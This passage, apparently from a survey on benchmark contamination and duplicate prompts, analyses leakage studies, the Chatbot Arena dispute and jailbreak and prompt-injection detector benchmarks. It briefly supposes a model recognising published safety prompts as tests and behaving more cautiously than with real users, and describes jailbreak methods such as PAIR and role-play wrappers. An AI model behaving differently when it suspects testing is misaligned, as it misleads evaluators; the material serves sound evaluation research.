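Paraphrases are also hard to notice during training. The Soofi S developers tracked benchmark scores through the late phase in which the GPQA material entered and saw nothing suspicious. According to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, the paraphrases made up so little of the data that they raised the score slowly, as real progress would. The developers now also screen their final training data for shared n-grams. This screening could miss paraphrases, so their list of permitted dataset parts is probably better protection.

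Other audits have found almost no overlap. *SRPO* (2026) compares OpenThoughts-3, a dataset for training models to reason, with seven benchmarks, and flags any item that shares a run of eight tokens. It finds only three, all from MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, and these share only stock phrases such as "find the value of x such that". This is strong evidence against widespread word-for-word copying, if the search worked as described. But it is surprising that such a strict rule found no stock phrases in the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, and the result is little evidence against paraphrased copies.

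An audit's result also depends on which data it examines. In *OPTIMSYN*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the Tülu decontamination tools to look for exact text, shared 5-grams and similar embeddings. All their contamination scores were below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, they describe comparing the benchmarks with the validation set that guided the generation of their training data, not with the training data itself. For medicine, they say this validation set was the official test split of MedQA, which is also one of their benchmarks, yet they found no exact matches between the two. Either they scored their models on other MedQA questions, or the search missed obvious copies.

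Decontamination protects only the benchmarks that developers include in the search. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) compares common training datasets with tests of computer security knowledge. It reports modest overlap between one of these tests, CyberMetric-500, and the Tülu 3 data. Lambert and colleagues had cleaned that data for their own evaluations, which did not include CyberMetric. The real overlap may be smaller, because most of the matches came from embeddings, and texts about computer security tend to have similar embeddings anyway.

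## Whether seeing a prompt without its answer changes the result

A model can train on a test prompt without seeing the right answer. People usually copy prompts between repositories without the answers, and the responses in a chat log may be wrong. In most controlled experiments, training on prompts alone raised scores little or not at all, while training on prompts with correct answers often raised them a lot. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests are probably an exception, because the right response is clear from the request alone.

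### Three kinds of exposure

The earlier maths problem, "If 3 pens cost $6, what do 5 pens cost?", could appear in training data in three ways.

| Exposure | What the training data contain | Typical source |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | The problem | A list of prompts on GitHub |
| Prompt with the correct answer | The problem and "$10" | A copy of the benchmark |
| Prompt with an answer generated later | The problem and a chatbot's reply, which might be "$12" | A chat log, or a dataset with new responses |

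*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) uses "input contamination" for exposure to a prompt without its answer and "input-and-label contamination" for exposure to both. It describes the second as generally worse, because a model can memorise which answer goes with which question. Neither term fits a prompt paired with an answer generated later, although such pairs are common in prompt datasets.

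There is a good argument that seeing a prompt without its answer is harmless. A model that has read the pen problem has learned to predict the words of the problem, but it is tested on the answer. Developers often fine-tune a model to predict only the response, so it would learn nothing from a prompt without one.

Even without answers, prompts show a model the subject matter, wording and format of a test, which might help it. Some prompts also contain part of the answer. A multiple-choice question lists the options, and the chemistry tutor prompt states the behaviour its test checks.

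### Experiments with and without answers

An early experiment had mixed results. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters. The training data included no test items for some models, only the text of the items for others, and the text with the test's instructions and correct answers for the rest. The table gives averages over three training runs. F1 measures the word overlap between a model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100.

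| Test | No test items | Text only | Text and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (whether a film review is positive), accuracy | 48.3% | 54.9% | 51.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions), accuracy | 22.9% | 23.0% | 23.1% |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage), F1 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 11.5 |

On SST-2, the text alone helped more than the text with answers. But a model that always answered "positive" would have scored 55.8%, so the gain may only reflect a change in how often the models guessed each label. The MMLU scores are all below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. SQuAD is more informative. The text alone added 0.7 points there, and the text with answers added 2.4.

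Larger models show a clearer difference. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens and tested them on translation. They first removed test items that already had a match in the training data. They then added 1, 10 or 100 copies of the sentences to translate, which serve as the prompts here, the correct translations, or both to the training data.

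They scored translations with BLEU, which measures similarity to a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Training on test sentences paired with their translations raised scores by up to 30 points for the larger model and about 9 for the smaller one. Training on the original sentences alone had small, inconsistent effects, and adding more copies made little difference. Any gains were about the same on a newer test that the models had not seen, so they were not specific to the copied sentences. The main weakness is that the team used only one random starting point and one order of the training data for each model size.

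Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, found much the same for programming tasks. They tested two larger models, LLaMA with 33 billion parameters and StarCoder with 15.5 billion. Retraining these would have cost too much, so the researchers compared test items found in the models' published training data with altered versions the models had not seen. Only items that appeared in training with their answers had a significant effect, raising scores by 6% to 22% in code generation and by 7% to 18% in code summarisation, relative to the altered versions. This method is less reliable than retraining because the alterations may have changed the difficulty, although the researchers tried to keep it constant.

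The two studies had different results when prompts and answers appeared separately in training data. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect. Kocyigit and colleagues found that including source sentences and their translations separately raised scores more than including translations alone, but less than including matched pairs. A model might therefore sometimes connect a test prompt in one file with its answer in another, which would matter for benchmarks that publish questions and answers separately.

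*Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (Dubey, 2024) reports the most direct comparison for prompts without answers. Dubey trained some models on the text of test items and others on different text from the same source, so both groups could learn the test's subject and style, but only the first saw its items. Across 25 classification tasks and three models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, Dubey found no evidence that seeing the test items gave an unfair advantage.

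These results support the view that prompt-only exposure is usually harmless on tests with separate answers. However, an experiment can miss a one-point gain, which could still change the ranking of two closely matched models.

### The number of copies and later training

When the training data do include answers, the number of copies matters a great deal. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into training data, in the form later used for testing. They compared each model's accuracy on these questions with its accuracy on 10,000 questions it had not seen.

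| Model size | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 1.6 billion parameters | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Before the experiment, Bordt and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the benchmarks, because an "unseen" question might otherwise have had a close copy among the seen ones. They report that all the commonly used benchmarks they examined contained near-duplicates or questions that revealed the answer to another.

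The models in the table trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. Many recent models train on far more data, so they have more time to forget the questions. When Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions early and then trained the smallest model on new text totaling five times the amount set by that rule, the advantage disappeared, even for questions with 144 copies. Some of the advantage remained when the model kept training on the same 100 million tokens instead of new text.

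The team also tested OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Four copies of each question raised its accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. The team then continued training for 13% of the time left in the original schedule, and 87% of the gain disappeared.

How much a model forgets depends on when the copies appear in training. Kocyigit and colleagues found that late exposure left a larger final effect than early exposure, and that copies spread throughout training had the largest effect. Developers often add prompt datasets in the last stages of training, when little new text follows, so models are less likely to forget them.

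A model can also appear to have forgotten test items even though some of the effect of seeing them remains. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, trained four models with 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. The first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test items from GSM8K and MBPP, with answers. By the end, the contaminated models had little or no advantage over clean ones. The researchers then trained both groups further on separate maths and programming problems, and the gap returned, exceeding 2 percentage points in nearly every case and reaching 4 points in the smallest model.

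It is unclear how much of this gap is due to chance. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so if two equally good models each score about 50% and their results are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends almost 4 points either way. Most of the gaps are smaller than that. They consistently favour the contaminated models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the researchers did not repeat the training with different random starting points.

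The result also depended on the method of further training. Training models to imitate worked solutions increased the advantage only on the contaminated tests. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its own answers are correct, increased the advantage both on those tests and on similar ones the models had not seen. Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that some of the gain after reinforcement learning was a real improvement in ability.

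By contrast, *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found only memorisation. The researchers trained models with up to 344 million parameters on as many as 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, including worked solutions. With 10 copies or fewer, the models solved almost no problems. With about 100 copies, they solved nearly all of them, but performance fell to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

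These models had almost no mathematical ability before they saw the copies, so the experiment provides little evidence about a strong model that could learn a method from a worked solution. It does show that a model may need many copies to reproduce a long answer. It also suggests checking for memorisation by rewording the test and seeing whether the score falls. Another check is to make the model choose its words more randomly, which Schaeffer and colleagues found cut the score of a heavily contaminated model by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models with little contamination.

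### When the answer comes later

None of these experiments paired copied test prompts with answers that a model generated later. The effect of training on such pairs probably depends on how good the answers are. A chatbot's correct solution to the pen problem is as useful to another model as the benchmark's own answer, but training on a wrong reply such as "$12" could lower the score.

The effect is harder to predict for a test without a single correct answer, because the later responses may teach preferences that conflict with those used to score the test. This may have happened with the Skywork data.

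Reinforcement learning can teach a model the answer to a prompt that was copied without one. A developer who finds the pen problem on GitHub can add a program that checks whether the answer is $10. The model then generates answers until one is correct, and training makes that answer more likely. This is easiest for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result.

### Refusal tests

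In a refusal test, the researcher sends a model harmful requests and counts how often it refuses. A leaked prompt such as "Give me instructions for building a bomb" reveals the expected response, even if nobody publishes an answer key.

Developers can also easily turn such prompts into training examples. A team that collects harmful requests from public lists can attach a version of one polite refusal to every request, without needing an expert to check the answers or knowing that some of the requests are in a benchmark. Doing the same with 500 competition maths problems would require 500 correct solutions.

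Suppose a model refuses 80% of new harmful requests. If 30% of a benchmark's requests were in its training data with refusals, and it refuses all of those, it will score 86%. The extra 6 points don't measure how it would treat a request it has not seen. The score would be fair only if the same training made the model equally likely to refuse new requests, which is the goal of safety training.

When a benchmark contains near-duplicate prompts, a leaked prompt can also affect results on prompts that did not leak. AdvBench averages about nine requests per harmful behaviour. If every behaviour had exactly nine and a random tenth of all requests leaked, about 61% of the behaviours would have at least one leaked request. A model that had learned to refuse one request for bomb-making instructions would probably also refuse many of the others.

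A leaked request can lower the score instead if the attached response is harmful. Chat logs contain many jailbreaks, and some of the logged responses probably comply. Training on such conversations without filtering them would teach the model to comply too. A researcher therefore has to look at the response as well as the prompt to predict the effect of a match.

Published safety prompts could also teach a model to recognise a test. Research papers and blog posts quote requests from AdvBench and explain their purpose. A model that associates this wording with testing might behave more cautiously than it would with an ordinary user. Its refusal rate would then be misleading even if it had never seen a refusal of those requests.

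The experiments above cover mathematics, programming, translation, classification and exam questions, so they do not measure these effects on refusals. A researcher could measure them by writing new requests for the same harmful behaviours in a different style and comparing the refusal rates. If a model refused the published requests much more often, its published score would be too high. A smaller difference would be hard to interpret, because the new requests might be easier or harder to recognise as harmful.

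Tests based on system prompts have a similar weakness. If a tutoring prompt includes "Never give the final answer", a model can infer what a good response looks like, so a developer can generate suitable training responses from the prompt alone. The test is still harder to memorise than a refusal test, because a good tutor has to respond to what the student writes.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

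Chatbot Arena seems well protected against contamination because its users keep writing new prompts. The organisation that runs it, now called Arena, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* disagree about how much the new prompts protect its rankings.

Arena analysed 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024. It counted a prompt as a duplicate if its embedding similarity to an earlier prompt was at least 0.7, a threshold its staff chose by reading examples. On a typical day, about 75% of prompts had no match from any previous day.

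Arena also looked for repetition within the same day, but its figures are inconsistent. It first reports that 65% of prompts matched an earlier prompt, which would leave only 35% unique. It then reports that removing repeats by the same user on the same day raised the share of unique prompts "from 65% to 80%".

The figure of 65% unique fits better with the rest of the analysis. In that case 35% of prompts were repeats, and Arena attributes 60% of the repeats to the same user. If those same-user repeats were removed, about 82% of the remaining prompts would be unique, close to the reported 80%. If 65% of prompts were repeats, the same calculation would give only 57%.

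Under 1% of users' prompts matched an item in a popular benchmark. This makes it unlikely that a model could rank highly on Chatbot Arena just by memorising benchmarks. Many benchmark items could still appear in chat logs, since one copy of each of GSM8K's 1,319 problems would make up less than 0.4% of the prompts analysed.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* focuses more on developers who train on prompts from Chatbot Arena itself. Several of its authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, so they had access to prompts that Arena had not deduplicated. They examined 197,217 single-message conversations from November 2024 to April 2025. Removing duplicates shrank the collection by 20.1% on average, and by 26.5% in March.

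Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close matches by embedding. Arena found a much higher rate, 25%, but it compared each day with all earlier days in its data and used a much looser threshold for a match. These rates are not good estimates of how many points a developer could gain, because many repeated prompts are just greetings.

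The researchers then tested whether Arena data would help a model. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures, in which 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples came from Chatbot Arena. They tested the three resulting models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts selected from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the fine-tuned model won.

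| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while the score on MMLU fell slightly. The researchers conclude that access to Arena data can help a model do well on Arena without improving it in general. They estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data, so some companies could benefit much more than others.

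Arena, then called LMArena, disputed several of the paper's claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the 112% gain was measured on ArenaHard, which uses a fixed set of prompts and a language model as judge. Chatbot Arena has changing prompts and human voters, so the experiment did not show that a model would gain as much there. In the response, Arena did not challenge the paper's figures for repeated prompts.

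This objection is partly right. The paper defends ArenaHard by citing a 98.6% correlation between its results and Chatbot Arena's rankings. That correlation shows that the two tests usually rank existing models in a similar order, but not that training on Arena data would improve both results equally, because a model could learn habits that GPT-4o rates more highly than people do. The abstract of the NeurIPS conference version still gives the 112% figure but identifies it as an ArenaHard result.

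The two sides also argued about private testing, which the paper treats as a larger problem. It found that some companies had tested many unreleased models on the site and could publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Arena replied that every developer could test models privately, and that the advantage would be about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and would shrink as more votes arrived. Willison, a software developer and blogger, criticised Arena's first response for ignoring the incentive to choose the best score. Private testing is also relevant to contamination, because each extra model a company tests gives it more users' prompts.

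### Repeated prompts or a familiar style

The ArenaHard gain could have come from training on copies of particular test prompts, or from learning what Arena prompts are generally like and which kinds of answers do well. Removing duplicates would prevent only the first.

Copies alone are unlikely to explain the whole gain. Suppose that 9% of the ArenaHard prompts had a close match in the training data, the same rate as between December and January. Even if the model went from winning 23.5% of comparisons on those prompts to winning all of them, its overall win rate would rise by only 6.9 points. The actual increase was 26.4 points. Copies could explain all of it only if at least 35% of the test prompts had a match and the model won on every one.

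The researchers call ArenaHard a held-out set, but its prompts came from the same site as the training data, so copies could still be in the training mixture if nobody searched for them. Even then, the copies would have come with other models' responses, and imitating those would not necessarily make the fine-tuned model beat Llama.

Most of the gain more likely comes from the general style of Arena data. Both the training conversations and ArenaHard contain open-ended requests from people trying out chatbots. The model with no Arena data had trained partly on mathematics, programming and multilingual tasks, so it probably had less practice with such requests. The MMLU results do not show whether the model became more helpful in general, because a multiple-choice exam does not measure how well a model writes long answers.

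Training on requests from Chatbot Arena's users is a sensible way for a company to make a model that pleases people like them. But if the company presents the model's ranking as a measure of general ability, the comparison with models that had less of this practice is misleading.

Researchers can separate the effect of seeing the exact prompts from the effect of learning their style by testing a model on three sets of prompts: ones it trained on, unseen ones from the same source, and unseen ones from another source that test the same skill. A higher score on the first set than on the second suggests that seeing the exact prompts helped. A higher score on the second than on the third suggests that learning the style helped, provided the sets are equally difficult. Bordt and colleagues made the first comparison, using seen and unseen questions from the same benchmarks, so familiarity with the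 format does not fully explain the large effects they found.

That comparison can underestimate the total effect of contamination. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were trained on some of the published items in a bank of arithmetic problems. The models also learned the style of wording used throughout the bank, which could help them with items they had not seen. Unseen items from a contaminated benchmark are therefore an imperfect control, and measuring the rest of the gain requires new items in a different style.

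## How copies cross between groups that are meant to be separate

Split leakage is a common risk for researchers who train a classifier, a program that sorts prompts into types. They usually divide one collection at random into a training set and a test set, so copies of a prompt can land in both. The copy in the training set normally has the right label, so this leak is more likely to inflate a score than a prompt that reaches a company's training data without its answer. Shared prompts can also mislead researchers who don't train anything, if they treat two groups or two benchmarks as independent.

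### How often a random split separates copies

Suppose a researcher draws a share t of a large collection at random for testing and trains on the rest. Take a test prompt from a duplicate group of size k. Each of the other k − 1 copies is in the test set with probability t, so all of them are there with probability t^(k−1). Otherwise, at least one is in the training set. The chance of a leak is therefore

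P = 1 − t^(k−1).

| Copies in the group | 10% for testing | 20% for testing | 50% for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 99% | 96% | 75% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 94% |

A smaller test set makes a leak more likely because more of the copies end up in training. If 20% of the data is set aside for testing, each copy has an 80% chance of being in the training set, compared with 1% in the earlier example of a developer collecting public data.

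The GitHub collection of Basmov and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. The version with 85,209 prompts has 27,569 surplus copies of 8,169 prompts, so 35,738 prompts (41.9%) belong to duplicate groups. If a random 20% of the collection were used as a test set, the published group sizes imply that about 39% of it, or roughly 6,700 of 17,000 prompts, would have an exact copy in training. If every group were a pair, 80% of the test prompts from duplicate groups would have a copy in training, which is 34% of the test set. If every group were very large, nearly all of them would, or about 42% of the test set. The 39% estimate is higher than the collection's surplus rate of 32% because the surplus rate leaves out the first copy in each group, which can leak as easily as the others.

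The effect on the score depends on how much better the classifier does on leaked prompts. If it is right on a share a of new prompts and a share b of leaked ones, and a share s of the test set has leaked, then

measured accuracy = a + s(b − a).

If 39% of the test set had leaked, a classifier that is right on all the leaked prompts and 70% of the new ones would score 82%.

This assumes that copies have the same label, as they would if the classifier were predicting a prompt's subject. The assumption fails if the label depends on where the prompt came from. The chemistry tutor prompt is in both a teacher's repository and a student's. A classifier trained on the teacher's copy would learn that a teacher wrote the prompt and mislabel the student's copy, so the leak would lower its score.

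### What copies did to models of program code

Researchers who train models on program code met this problem before prompts were widely collected. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, searched ten public code collections for near-duplicates by comparing the names and literal values (such as numbers and quoted text) in each pair of files. The collections' creators had already tried to remove exact copies, but if 40% of each collection were set aside at random for testing, between 6% and 78% of the test items would still be expected to have a close copy in the training data.

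Allamanis then trained several models on data that still contained duplicates and tested each one twice. One test set included files with copies in the training set, and the other left those files out. In the table, F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of a model's predictions that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.

| Task and model | Measure | Copies left out | Copies included |
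|---|---|---|---|
| Next piece of JavaScript code, small neural model | Accuracy | 49.1% | 55.1% |
| The same task, names chosen by programmers only | Accuracy | 8.6% | 17.7% |
| Names of variables, JsNice | Accuracy | 34.4% | 55.0% |
| Quoted text in code, PHOG | Accuracy | 25.6% | 43.9% |
| Names of functions in Java, code2vec | F1 | 44.7 | 51.0 |

Copies helped models most in predicting rare items. A model can predict much of a program's punctuation from common coding patterns, but it can hardly predict an unusual name unless it was trained on a copy of the file. By the same reasoning, leaked prompts should affect a study more if it predicts something specific, such as the next sentence of a prompt, than if it predicts a broad category.

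Part of the difference may come from the kind of files that were duplicated. Many of the duplicated JavaScript files were configuration files. If these are easier to predict than other code, leaving them out of the test would lower any model's score, whether or not the model had memorised them. But Allamanis also found that the gap widened as the small neural model was made larger, which fits memorisation better, since a larger model can store more of what it has seen. A model that can memorise more may therefore rank higher on a test with copies than another model that is equally good on new material.

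Also removing duplicates from the training data made most of the models slightly better on new code, though JsNice got worse, possibly because it had less data to learn from. The duplicates therefore mainly distorted the measured scores and had little effect on how well the models performed on new code.

These results should carry over reasonably well to prompts in application code, because copying a file also copies any prompts in it. They are weaker evidence about chat logs, where repetition has other causes.

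Allamanis also describes a case in which copies belong in the test. People who used JsNice to recover variable names in scrambled code often submitted files that included parts of common libraries, so the tool needed to recognise libraries it had been trained on. Programs that screen prompts for attacks are similar, because attackers reuse jailbreaks that work. A test with many familiar jailbreaks could fairly estimate how well such a program performs in daily use, but not how well it would handle a new attack.

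### When a classifier learns to recognise the dataset

A classifier can also do well on a test when its training data contains no copies of the test prompts. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The classifiers used the internal activity of a language model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, as it processed each prompt, rather than the text itself.

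Fomin first used ordinary cross-validation, which divides the pooled prompts into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The AUROC was 0.996. Fomin then held out one whole dataset at a time and trained on the others, and the AUROC for all the held-out prompts together was 0.912. The classifier therefore ranked 0.4% of pairs of malicious and harmless prompts in the wrong order in the first test and 8.8% in the second. AUROC also fell with three other language models, by between 0.080 and 0.165.

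A likely reason is that the classifier learned what each dataset looks like. Fomin merged two similar datasets, which left 17. Six of these contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones. One of the harmless datasets consists of emails from the energy company Enron. A classifier that recognises these emails can label them all correctly without having learned anything about attacks. Fomin also trained a separate classifier to predict which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing.

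Datasets can have recognisable styles even without repeated prompts, as Suh and Chang's classifier showed with deduplicated chat logs.

Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates across datasets. All were harmless prompts, such as stock instructions and email headers, shared by two or more of the harmless datasets. Holding out a whole dataset eliminates leakage only from copies within that dataset, although Fomin writes that it eliminates the leakage from these duplicates too. If the same instruction is in two datasets, holding out one leaves the other copy in training.

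Removing these duplicates would therefore not close the gap. The cross-validation result is already nearly perfect, so it would probably change little, while the held-out result could fall because the held-out set would lose some easy harmless prompts. Fomin also concludes that deduplication would, if anything, widen the gap.

The audit covered copies across datasets, so copies within a dataset might still have raised the cross-validation result, though they are unlikely to explain most of it. Suppose that prompts without copies were as hard in cross-validation as in the held-out test, and that the classifier correctly ranked every pair in which at least one prompt had a copy. Then about 79% of the prompts would need copies to reduce the error from 8.8% to 0.4% (0.21² × 8.8% ≈ 0.4%).

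The evidence for style is indirect. Fomin identified 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, but removing them hardly changed the results, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the gap. Some of the gap probably reflects attacks that are new to the classifier, since holding out a dataset can remove a whole method of attack from training. Datasets with a single label do not explain the entire gap, because accuracy on five datasets with both malicious and harmless prompts was still 12.5 percentage points lower when the dataset was held out.

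Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, provide further evidence that preventing leaks does not ensure that a classifier works on other sources. Their dataset has 35,000 prompts for testing detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a model will read. A language model had paraphrased many of the prompts, so they kept all versions of each original on the same side of the split, and they found no exact overlap between the training and test sets. One detector reached an F1 above 0.98 (out of 1) on the test set, but wrongly flagged about a third of 872 harmless prompts about security from other public sources.

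Those prompts were chosen because they resemble attacks, so some of the errors occurred because the prompts are hard to classify. Shire and Kim then added similar harmless prompts to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on a set of prompts written for the benchmark, but many remained on prompts from public sources. The detectors had apparently learned the style of the added examples better than the general difference between discussing an attack and making one.

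A deduplicated split shows how well a classifier handles new prompts from the same sources. For a classifier that will be used on prompts from other sources, testing on an entire held-out dataset is more relevant, provided that the training data contains no closely related dataset.

AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of direct harmful requests. When Fomin held them out one at a time, the classifier detected about 71% of their requests. When both were held out of training together, it detected only about 45%. Training on one dataset had apparently helped the classifier detect requests from the other, even though the audit found no malicious duplicates across datasets. The drop doesn't measure similarity alone, because removing both datasets also left the classifier with few examples of direct harmful requests.

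### Comparing groups that share prompts

Shared prompts can distort a comparison even without a classifier. Suppose that prompts written by teachers average 120 words and prompts written by students average 80. If the same prompts make up a share c of both groups, they add the same amount to both averages, so

measured difference = (1 − c) × difference between the other prompts.

When 10% of each group is shared, the difference shrinks from 40 words to 36. Standard significance tests are also more likely to miss the difference, because they treat the groups as independent samples. Variation among the shared prompts cancels out when the researcher subtracts one average from the other, but the usual standard error still includes it.

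Prompts shared between libraries would probably have little effect on most comparisons. In the libraries Li and colleagues studied, prompts that recurred across repositories made up 2.7% of the collection, which would reduce a 40-word difference to about 39. The effect could be larger when comparing small repositories, since a few widely copied prompts would make up a larger part of each.

Copies can also exaggerate the difference between two groups, rather than make them look similar, if they are more common in one group. Suppose that teachers' prompts average 120 words and students' prompts average 80 without the copies. If the copied prompts average 300 words and make up 10% of the teachers' collection but only 1% of the students', the averages rise to 138 and about 82 words, and the difference grows from 40 words to about 56.

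A study of which prompts teachers and students use should keep the prompts that appear in both groups, but a study of how each group writes should remove them from both, or assign each one to its author's group if the author is known.

### Benchmarks with items in common

When a safety method does well on two benchmarks, the second result is weaker confirmation of the first if the benchmarks share items.

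Nearly half of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful behaviours come from HarmBench or from datasets that influenced it. Chao and colleagues took 27 from HarmBench or from a 2023 competition whose behaviours later became part of HarmBench, and another 18 from AdvBench. They wrote the remaining 55 themselves. Mazeika and colleagues modelled 200 of HarmBench's 510 behaviours on existing datasets, including AdvBench and the set from the same competition.

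The direct overlap is modest. If two benchmarks have n₁ and n₂ items, share m of them, and results on different items are independent and equally variable, the correlation between the sampling errors of their scores is

r = m / √(n₁n₂).

The two benchmarks contain 100 and 510 behaviours and share 27, so together they have about 583 different behaviours rather than 610. The estimated dependence between them is 27/√(100 × 510), or 0.12. If the selection of items for one benchmark was lucky, the selection for the other would be only slightly more likely to be lucky too. The true dependence is probably somewhat greater, because behaviours with different wording can still come from the same idea.

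JailbreakBench's results by source show that inherited items can behave differently from new ones. PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request until another complies, succeeded against the model Vicuna on 58% of the new behaviours, 83% of those from AdvBench and 81% of those from HarmBench or the competition. It succeeded on about 69% of all 100 behaviours, so a researcher who used only the new ones would have reported a noticeably weaker attack.

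Chao and colleagues attribute such differences to the mix of topics in each group, and familiarity with the older items does not seem to explain them. The team that created AdvBench also developed another attack, GCG, yet its success rates against Vicuna were similar, at 80%, 83% and 78%. Chance can also produce large differences because only 18 behaviours came from AdvBench.

Shared items cause a more serious problem when developers use one benchmark to improve a method and the other to test it. Mazeika and colleagues divide HarmBench into 100 behaviours for development and 410 for testing. They forbid developers to tune an attack or defence on the test behaviours, or on behaviours with the same meaning. A developer who tunes a defence on JailbreakBench could break this rule without looking at HarmBench. If the 27 shared behaviours were spread evenly across HarmBench, about 22 of them would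 be in its test set.

Different tests within one benchmark can overlap too. Shire and Kim provide five extra sets for testing detectors under particular conditions, but they built two of them mainly from prompts in their ordinary test set. One contains 405 test prompts in disguised form, for instance with letters replaced by numbers. The other, which compares types of attack, takes 2,288 of its 2,297 prompts from the test set. Shire and Kim state the overlap and do not count these as new prompts. The disguised prompts are useful for measuring the disguise's effect, but a good result on the second set largely repeats the test result, broken down by type of attack.

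The two studies of detectors both use prompts from the Qualifire, deepset and Dolly datasets, so their agreement is not completely independent. However, these datasets supplied only about 4% of the prompts in Shire and Kim's main dataset, and shared prompts alone are unlikely to explain why both studies found weaker results on prompts from other sources.

### Merged collections of attack prompts

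Merging datasets makes it harder to tell which ones are separate. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on language models and defences against them, introduces JailbreakDB. This dataset combines 445,752 jailbreaks from 48 sources with 1,094,122 harmless prompts from 14 sources. Each jailbreak has one text for the system prompt and one for the user's message.

Training a detector on JailbreakDB or another merged dataset may expose it to much of a test set that has a different name. Holding out one of JailbreakDB's 48 sources would not fully solve this, since the same prompts might also be in another source.

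Jailbreaks raise a further difficulty because many combine a harmful request with a wrapper meant to make the model comply, such as an instruction to play a character who has no rules. If 100 prompts use the same wrapper, each with a different request, no two are exact duplicates, but a random 20% test set would almost certainly share the wrapper with the training set. A jailbreak detector could then score well by recognising the wrapper. Splitting by wrapper tests whether the detector can catch jailbreaks that use new wrappers, while splitting by request tests whether it can catch new requests in familiar wrappers.

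Two of the 18 datasets Fomin used, Mosscap and Gandalf, contain attempts to make a model reveal a secret password, and Fomin had given both the same system prompt. If they had stayed separate, holding out one would have left the same system prompt and goal in the training data through the other. Fomin therefore merged them before holding out whole datasets.

For their main comparison of attacks and defences, Hong and colleagues used a sample of 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and AIR-Bench instead of JailbreakDB. Because the sample includes HarmBench requests, a similar result on HarmBench would only partly confirm the findings. The sample is also unrepresentative by design, since half are requests that models often answered even without an attack and half are requests they usually refused.

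JailbreakDB includes notes on where its prompts came from. A researcher can use them to check whether a planned test set is among the sources, which would be much harder with a merged collection that kept only the text.

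## Removing copies and recording where prompts came from

Anyone who collects public prompts can remove most word-for-word copies and prevent most split leakage by following a fixed series of steps. Contamination is harder to prevent because a prompt may already be in training data that the collector can't see.

### The procedure

1. Record the source, author, date and licence of every prompt at the time of collection. Once someone has merged the text into a larger dataset, this information is often impossible to recover.
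2. Normalise a copy of each prompt, and keep the original. Matching works better on uniform text, but the model should receive what the author wrote.
3. Group prompts with identical normalised text, keep one from each group, and store the number of copies. A later study may need the counts as weights.
4. Group near-duplicates, using a stated n-gram length and threshold. Otherwise one changed word can hide a copy.
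5. Read pairs that score just above and just below the threshold. Software can't tell a harmless edit from one that reverses an instruction.
6. Assign whole groups, not single prompts, to the training set or the test set. This prevents leakage without deleting anything.
7. Search known training data for the test prompts. Cleaning a collection does nothing about copies that a model has met elsewhere.
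8. Publish the rule and the number of prompts removed at each step. Readers can then judge whether the rule was too loose or too strict, and other researchers can repeat it.

Normalising can go further than converting text to lower case and collapsing repeated spaces. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes a pretraining dataset built mainly from permissively licensed text, also removes common English words before it compares 13-grams with test sets. To reduce false matches on stock phrases, it also filters out boilerplate such as exam instructions and ignores any 13-gram that occurs in a benchmark's own training questions. But lists of common words often include "not", so removing those words could make "Do not give the final answer" identical to "Do give the final answer". This risk is acceptable when a person will check the matches, but not when a rule deletes prompts automatically.

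### Ten prompts, cleaned

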